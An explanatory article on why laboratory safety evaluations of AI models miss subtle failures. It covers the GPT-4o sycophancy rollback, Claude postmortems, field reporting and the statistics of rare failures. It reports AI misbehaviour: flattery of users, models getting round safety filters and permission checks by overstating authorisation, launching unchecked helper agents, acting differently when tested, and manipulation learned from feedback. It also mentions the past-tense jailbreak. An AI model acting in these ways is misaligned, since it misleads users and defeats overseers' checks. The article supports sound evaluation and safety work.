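# Why laboratory safety evaluations miss some failures of AI models, and how field reports are used to find them

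## What laboratory evaluations check and which failures they can miss

A laboratory evaluation of an AI model is a test that people run under conditions they choose, usually before release. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write computer code or operate other software. Developers use laboratory evaluations to decide whether a model is fit for deployment, meaning real use inside or outside the company that made it, and what restrictions to put on it. The tests reveal many faults in time, but some faults appear only once large numbers of people are using the model.

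### The checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing routine in detail. The company published it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had done well in testing but then flattered users to a worrying degree. The stages of testing overlap in practice, and only the last has a fixed place in the order, because it involves real users.

Testing usually starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as five hundred algebra problems with their solutions. Testers run them offline, meaning without users, to learn how well a model does one kind of task and whether it has improved on the previous model. OpenAI had benchmarks for mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and treated the scores as a stand-in for how useful the model would be. Benchmarks are attractive because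 they test different models on exactly the same questions. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, notes that a model may have been trained on the questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Multiple-choice formats also let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut that wouldn't help on a real task.

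Safety tests are also offline, but they check whether the model helps with things it should refuse, or answers badly where a bad answer could hurt someone. At OpenAI in 2025, these tests could block a release. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and questions about subjects such as suicide and health. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

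The range of tests has widened since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model released with different levels of safeguards, covers seven areas, and its safety tests include long conversations as well as single requests. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but did better once Anthropic added the standing safety instructions it uses on its own website. A safety score therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and may not describe the product of a business that runs the same model under different instructions.

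In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, which is fixed, a red team can change its approach after every answer, so it can find out whether and how a determined person could get something harmful out of the model. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Companies now automate part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that earlier testing had found, and ran new rounds of attacks with automated red-teaming tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that when a red team finds nothing, this does not show that the risk is low, because the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model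 can use.

In an expert spot check, which OpenAI's staff call a "vibe check", people who know how the model should behave talk to it and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful in ordinary use. This judgment is partly a matter of taste. Spot checks can catch faults that nobody anticipated, so they are well suited to finding odd changes in the model's manner. But they produce only an impression, and it takes some courage to hold back a release because of an impression when the evaluation scores are good.

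The last check is a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others get the old one, and the developer compares their responses. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. The test shows whether people like the new version when the inputs come from users rather than testers. It shows little about anything the developer does not measure, and a misleading answer counts as a success if it pleases the user.

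Laboratory tests are the only way to look for severe harms before anyone is exposed to them. Waiting for users to report that a model can help build a biological weapon would be too dangerous. The test results change what companies release. Before launch, OpenAI established that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put the model at the "Critical" level of the company's risk framework, so OpenAI strengthened the protections around it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare expertise needed to make a new one. It gave the general public only Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards.

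Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and the test seemed to have become too easy to distinguish one strong model from another. Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive.

### Subtle failures

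Testers at least know to look for severe harms of this sort. A subtle failure is misbehaviour that looks acceptable in a single answer, or that is too rare or gradual to change test scores much. Two invented cases show how these failures can differ.

A tester who reads replies one at a time can miss a failure that develops over many conversations. For example, a woman talks to a chat assistant every evening for a month about a quarrel with her sister. Each reply is warm and sensible and leans slightly to her side, and a tester who read any one of them would pass it. By the fourth week, the assistant treats it as an established fact that the sister is acting in bad faith, and suggests not answering the sister's messages.

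In the other case, a hospital uses an assistant to summarise doctors' notes. The assistant copies doses correctly except when the note is in Portuguese, the dose has a decimal comma (standard in Portuguese), and the patient's record is in English. It then changes 2,5 mg to 25 mg. The developer's test set of two thousand notes came from English-speaking hospitals and includes no such note, so the assistant's score is excellent. A busy nurse may not notice the error, because 25 mg is an ordinary dose for some drugs.

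Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures of deployed systems are of this quiet kind. They look like ordinary operation, arise from interactions between the model and the people and software around it, and build up over time. They also weaken the habits that would have caught them. For example, someone who has had fifty good answers checks the fifty-first less carefully. The article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such failures are, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of how many there are.

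Laboratory tests can also find failures that develop over many turns, as Anthropic's long test conversations show. But testers first have to think of a situation, such as a month-long family quarrel, and then find a way to simulate it.

It is easier to document that some failures are rare. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and a still rarer fault, in which the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off, occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. The hospital in the example is less likely to notice a failure, because the summary reads well and staff have no particular reason to compare it with the note.

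### Field reports

Someone may still notice a failure that laboratory evaluations missed, and it then matters whether they can tell a person able to act on it. A field report is a structured account of one specific behaviour of a deployed system, sent by someone who used it or was affected by it. The idea draws on *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that an organisation gather such accounts about one system over time and act on the patterns in them. One bad experience does not by itself establish a fault in the system, as the paper points out, but many similar ones may.

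In their scheme, a report can describe one exchange or a course of events over weeks, with or without a transcript. People other than users can also send reports. In the case of the quarrel, the sister could send one once she learns where the advice came from. "Structured" means that the form asks for what an investigator will need. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting faults and incidents. Developers said they need to know which model and version was involved, which product or website the person used to reach it, and where that person was. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

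Three other kinds of feedback are easy to confuse with field reports. One is the thumbs-down, a click on a single answer. It usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI says, but the developer has to guess what. It also depends on the user being displeased, and the woman in the example would have clicked thumbs-up all month.

A bug bounty programme pays people for finding faults, so its rules are strict. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, it accepted reports of planted text hijacking an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through other software) only if the person reporting the hijack could reproduce it at least half the time. It excluded jailbreaks. For faults outside its listed categories, the company would consider a reward case by case if they led directly to harm and had a discrete remedy. The decimal comma might qualify. The month of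 slightly partial advice almost certainly would not, because nobody could reproduce it on demand and no single correction would fix it. These conditions make sense for a programme that pays per finding, but a field report should not have to meet them.

Most public databases of AI incidents are compiled from news stories. Incidents are events in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans using facial-recognition software that the city had banned. The harm came from the decision to use the software, and a developer can't learn from the entry how the software behaves. A field report, by contrast, always describes the behaviour of a named system, and people can send one before any harm occurs. Journalists are also more likely to cover faults that make a good story. Dai and colleagues observe that GPT-4o's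 flattery spread quickly on social media because it affected almost everybody and was often funny. A dosing error that occurs only in Portuguese notes would affect fewer people and wouldn't be funny, so journalists would be less likely to cover it.

Automatic monitoring catches some failures that users never mention, but people still report many others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure covers service incidents in general and does not give a rate for subtle failures. The paper adds that when a fault's effects are diffuse, the developer may be unable to detect it unless the people affected report it.

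### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues write that performance on tests before deployment "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", a general problem they call the "evaluation gap". The gap applies both to what a model can do and to how it tends to behave. For example, a model may write code that passes a benchmark's automatic checks but needs hours of a programmer's work before anyone can use it.

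Bengio and colleagues cite two studies as evidence of risk. In one, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms surface only in deployment, which slightly overstates the result, since the researchers found the errors by experiment. The study is better evidence that the usual benchmarks were not measuring what had got worse. The second study is more directly about deployment. Across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.

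Laboratory evaluations miss some failures partly because people can write tests only for failures they have thought of. Sidhu and colleagues say that assessments before release test for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, and that unanticipated ones appear in real use. OpenAI drew much the same lesson from its own case, writing, "Our evals won't catch everything".

Evaluations can also miss failures for more specific reasons. Testers may run too few tests to find a rare fault. Their inputs may also be unrepresentative. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that most safety tests use handwritten, synthetic or deliberately tricky questions, which differ from what people ordinarily type. Unlike testers, real users come back night after night, leave out facts that matter and act on what they read. Models can often detect that they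 are being tested and may then behave differently, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. The measures may also be too coarse, so that an average over thousands of answers, or a count of satisfied clicks, holds steady while a fault spreads. Repeating the same test would help only with the first of these problems.

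## Three failures that users reported after the tests had passed

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is one of three cases in which a developer later explained in detail why its checks had passed a faulty product. The other two involve Anthropic's Claude, which gave some users worse answers in August 2025 and again, in a programming tool, in March 2026. The main account of each case comes from the developer, which had a reputation to protect. Journalists and users provide some independent evidence about GPT-4o and the programming tool, but almost all the evidence about the August 2025 case comes from Anthropic.

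### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

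The offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests that OpenAI ran before a release tracked sycophancy, although its published guidelines told the model to avoid it. The good results therefore did not show whether the model was sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that OpenAI should have had such a test, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what it would have shown.

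The spot check came closest to catching the fault. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users in the A/B test. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in its hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily. If these employees are right, OpenAI was already discussing sycophancy before the release, but had only the testers' impression to weigh against the usage figures.

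Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, recorded that OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

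Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI was now restoring. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman had also received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The public complaints in April therefore led OpenAI to reverse a sudden increase in flattery, but not to remove the flattery that was there before. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though the count does not show how many of these crises the flattery caused.

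OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was an expert's judgment and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to have volunteers try some updates before launch and give direct feedback.

### Thumbs-up clicks as a training reward

User feedback probably helped cause the failure as well as expose it. In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training then makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, or reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy,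 and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test also counted thumbs-up clicks, so a model trained to earn them would tend to do well in it whether or not its answers had improved. People exposed the fault by describing in words what the model was doing.

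In an A/B test at Meta, the chatbot version whose answers most often got a heart from users also scored lowest for helpfulness. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, and used its predictions as one of three reward signals. They compared versions that gave this signal no weight, a low weight and a higher weight, on at least a million prompts each. The share of answers with a heart, initially about one in a thousand, rose by 9.7% with the low weight and by 28% with the higher one. Helpfulness scores, which came from a separate model trained on expert judgments, fell by 4% and 16%. The version with the higher weight had also learned to say goodbye more, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%, and it sometimes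 said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced a fault that is much harder to spot than repeated goodbyes. They trained small open models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom approved when the model encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while it gave everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before the training.

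This partly answers Adler's question. A sycophancy test can miss flattery aimed at a small group, but GPT-4o's flattery in April was so widespread that even a simple test would probably have detected it. Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate the users and designed the feedback to be exploitable, so their experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often it does so in real products.

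Researchers disagree about how much training on human preferences contributes to sycophancy in general. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that the scoring model used to train Claude 2 sometimes rated sycophantic answers above truthful ones, but that selecting answers by its scores reduced some forms of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

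A mathematical result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) could reconcile these findings. Preference training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the model could already give, and whether they are depends on the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but often most strongly when agreement was appropriate. Yang and colleagues studied open training recipes, not clicks from a live product, so their result does not rule out OpenAI's new reward signal as a cause. It does suggest that a model can remain quite sycophantic without such a signal, which would fit the behaviour of the March version.

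### Claude's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

In the second case the model itself had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the bad answers to bugs in the systems that run Claude for its users. (A postmortem is an engineering team's account of a failure after the event.)

On August 5, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. It became far more common after August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread the load between servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.

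Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. The first, a wrong setting, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. Claude chooses each word, or piece of a word, from a list of probable ones, and the second bug sometimes dropped the most probable one from the list. This bug was in the software that translates Anthropic's programs into instructions for Google's chips. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

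Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Their scores also moved up and down by chance. Anthropic was not running quality tests continuously on the live systems, where the routing error occurred. The word-choice bug was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

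The reports from users were also confusing, because Claude could become much worse for one customer and not for another. One reason was that the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same person's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose that 1,000 people send 100 requests each and 0.8% of the requests are misrouted. If this happened at random, most people would get one bad answer or none. If the routing were perfectly sticky, eight people would have all their requests misrouted and the other 992 would have none. Anthropic's routing was somewhere in between, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The rate also depended on where people used Claude. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

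Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Users can avoid this problem by attaching the conversation to their complaint.

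Anthropic undid the setting behind the stray characters on September 2. On September 4, a month after the routing error first appeared, it began to release a fix for that error and undid the word-choice change for one model. It then found that user reports about an older model, Opus 3, matched the bug caused by the word-choice change, and undid the change there on September 12. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution.

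The company said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code lets Claude read and edit a software project's files and run commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traced weeks of complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

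On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests showed that at medium effort Claude was much faster on most tasks but slightly less intelligent, and Anthropic mistakenly thought users would accept the drop. The company explained the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7.

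The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. When a user resumed a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming quicker and cheaper. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. They also complained of reaching their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because the system could no longer reuse stored work from earlier turns.

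The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own daily use. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that started a new session and ran straight through would never trigger it. Many staff were also using an internal version of Claude Code, meant for trying out new features, instead of the public version. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One, on message queuing, ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

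The third change was an attempt to make Claude less wordy. On April 16, alongside the new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between uses of tools and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is easy to mistake for chance unless the test is large. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

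Some users gathered their own detailed evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool uses by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that Claude had shifted from reading the code first towards editing it straight away. TechRadar adds that an automatic check for Claude giving up early or asking for needless permission caught nothing in early March but about ten cases a day afterwards. These reports gave investigators specific behaviours to examine, with dates and counts. The symptoms mostly fit Anthropic's explanation, but Laurenzo thought the decline had begun around February, before the earliest of the three changes.

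Anthropic was slow to accept that something was wrong. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that users were largely to blame, and later said that it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Some users felt "gaslit", and many suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic replied that the faults had specific technical causes, but acknowledged that growing demand had stretched its systems. Anthropic itself describes the March 26 change as an efficiency improvement, which gives the suspicion some basis but does not show that the company knowingly accepted worse answers to save money.

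Nolan also cites TrustedSec, a security company that measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3% is the effect of a single instruction on one evaluation, whereas TrustedSec tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

Anthropic published the postmortem about seven weeks after the first change. It said that people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online had enabled it to find and fix the problems. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact version customers use, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change. It would gradually release any change that might make the model less intelligent.

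### Comparing the three cases

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude infrastructure, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Training, including a reward for thumbs-up clicks | Routing of requests and the software that runs the model | Default effort, stored reasoning, length of answers |
| Checks it passed | Offline tests and A/B test; some expert testers had doubts | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, small first release | Internal evaluations, code reviews, staff use |
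| Why it passed | No release test for sycophancy; users liked the new version | Noisy tests; no continuous quality tests on live systems | Accepted a known drop; missed idle sessions; tests too narrow |
| What users reported | Absurd flattery | Worse answers for some people, none for others | Forgetfulness, repetition, less careful work |
| How the developer found the cause | Reviewed the ingredients of the update | Investigated persistent reports and matched symptoms to bugs | Reproduced users' examples and tested the prompt line by line |
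| Time from release to remedy | 3 days to the start of the rollback | 30 days to the first routing fix | 34 days (effort), 15 (reasoning), 4 (length) |
| Main change to testing | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a release | Continuous quality tests on live systems | Staff use the public version; broader tests of prompts |

In all three cases, several changes overlapped, which made the cause harder to find. OpenAI could act within days because it could restore the whole previous version without knowing which change had caused the problem. Anthropic had to separate faults that had started on different dates and affected different people, which took weeks.

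Users could also compare the faulty product with what they had used before it got worse. A fault present from the first day allows no such comparison, which may be one reason the March version of GPT-4o stayed in use. Many of the people affected were also well placed to complain, because programmers who work with Claude Code all day can keep logs and count errors, which the nurse in the dosing example could not do.

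These three cases are on record because the reports eventually reached people who acted on them. When nobody reports a failure, or a developer dismisses the reports, there is usually no postmortem, so these cases cannot show how often reporting fails.

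## How much a clean test result shows about rare failures

If a developer runs 10,000 tests for a particular failure and finds none, the model may still fail in use. But the developer can calculate an upper limit on how often it would fail, assuming the test inputs resemble real ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of cases. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean result is about 90% after 100 tests, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000. Someone who sees 3,000 clean tests can be fairly confident that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, because a model that failed more often would rarely pass them all.

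Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The upper bound is then the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

upper bound ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works for n above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

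For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the model, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of real conversations.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would get through a test without failing once:

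| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100. About 300 clean tests are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and seven of the eight sets are that large. A clean result is much weaker evidence about rarer failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 times has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, and a model that fails once in 2,000 times has a 77% chance, so a clean result does little to distinguish them.

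### What counts as one test

The rule of three applies only to independent tests, but many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates. A model that handles one variation will probably handle the others too, so 25 variations provide less information than 25 unrelated prompts. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly results within a template are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 tests are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.1%, or 100,000 failures a day. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation, but the more exact method also raises the bound.

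A tester can also count the wrong thing. Anthropic reported in its published description of Claude 2 that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2% (95% range 0.3% to 3.1%). But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive answers rather than prompts, so the number of harmful answers is the one that matters for deployment.

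The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the scorer, often another AI model, detects. If it detects only half of them, 10,000 clean tests leave an upper bound of 0.06% instead of 0.03%.

In red teaming, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. But a single trial can provide strong evidence. Kaur gives an illustrative example of an attack that would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe model and once in ten against a safe one. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is safe become nine times higher. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 tests without a failure to raise the odds that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 by the same factor. A real red team would have to measure its own success rate by attacking a model that it knows to be unsafe, and Kaur writes that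 almost no laboratory reports the result.

### Why small declines go unseen

Developers also need to know whether a new version is worse than the old one, and finding out takes far more tests. About 300 clean tests can rule out a failure rate of 1%, but Kaur calculates that a developer needs 4,670 tests of each version to show reliably that the new one has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

The main obstacle is that test scores vary by chance. If a model can answer half of all questions of some kind, its score on a sample of 500 will usually fall between about 46% and 54%, so a three-point drop from one version to the next could easily be luck.

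Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a formula for the necessary sample size that medical researchers can memorise. For success rates it is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where n is the number of questions for each version, p is the average of the two success rates, and d is the difference that the tester wants to detect.

The 16 comes from two choices. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting a real difference of size d. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the formula from these choices. The standard error, a measure of how far apart two scores typically fall by luck, is √(2p(1 − p)/n). To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the tester should react only to measured differences of at least 1.96 standard errors. The real difference must be 0.84 standard errors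 larger than that, or 2.8 in all, for the measured difference to reach this threshold 80% of the time. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7p(1 − p)/d², and Lehr rounds the 15.7 up to 16.

Suppose a model's score falls from 50% to 47%. Then p is 0.485 and d is 0.03, and the formula gives about 4,400 questions for each version. Because the formula squares d, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions, or nearly 18,000. A benchmark of 500 algebra problems can reliably detect only drops of about nine points or more.

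Adding test questions reduces the effect of luck, but it won't reveal a decline if none of the questions involve the kind of task that has got worse. InfoQ attributes the missed 3% drop in Claude Code to evaluations that were too narrow.

Developers need fewer questions if they give both versions the same ones. As *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, the test then depends on the questions where only one version is right, and it gains power as the versions agree more often. Suppose the old version alone is right on 6.5% of questions and the new version alone on 3.5%. The overall drop is again three points, but by Lehr's rule, adapted to paired results, developers now need only about 900 questions.

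Sampling several answers to each question also makes the result more precise, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Sampling more answers cannot remove the chance error that comes from the choice of questions.

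*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors reported for typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Developers who rely on such figures will sometimes mistake chance variation for a real change, and will believe their tests can detect smaller declines than they can.

### Faults that an average hides

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score, however badly it damages each one. The drop in the average is the share of affected requests multiplied by the average drop in their scores. Anthropic's routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if the score of every affected answer had fallen from 100 to 0, the average would have fallen by only about 0.8 points.

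The drop would usually be smaller still. If a model normally gets half of the answers right, accuracy in the affected group can fall by at most 50 points, which lowers the overall average by 0.4 points. By Lehr's formula, detecting a drop of that size would take about 250,000 questions for each version.

Scoring the affected group separately takes far fewer test cases. In the invented hospital case, a few dozen Portuguese notes with decimal commas would expose a fault that changes every dose written that way. If such notes made up 0.1% of the total, the average score over all notes would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the developer has to suspect the right group in advance, and there are many ways to group the requests a model receives.

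### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three treats all passed tests alike, although some were close to failing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict on a single answer from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same prompt. The two verdicts agreed only 92.5% of the time, so a test with one answer per prompt would have misjudged about one prompt in 13.

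*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to forecast failures that have not yet happened. The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a request for a dangerous recipe once in 500 tries and refuses the rest, the elicitation probability is about 0.2%, and an ordinary test would almost certainly record a pass.

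Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include riskier ones. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Q(100) is therefore the threshold for the top 1% of queries, and roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among 100 queries. A test of 1,000 queries can measure Q(100) and Q(1,000), but a developer who expects 100,000 queries needs Q(100,000).

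To extend the measurements, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, written with the Greek letter psi:

ψ = −log(−log p)

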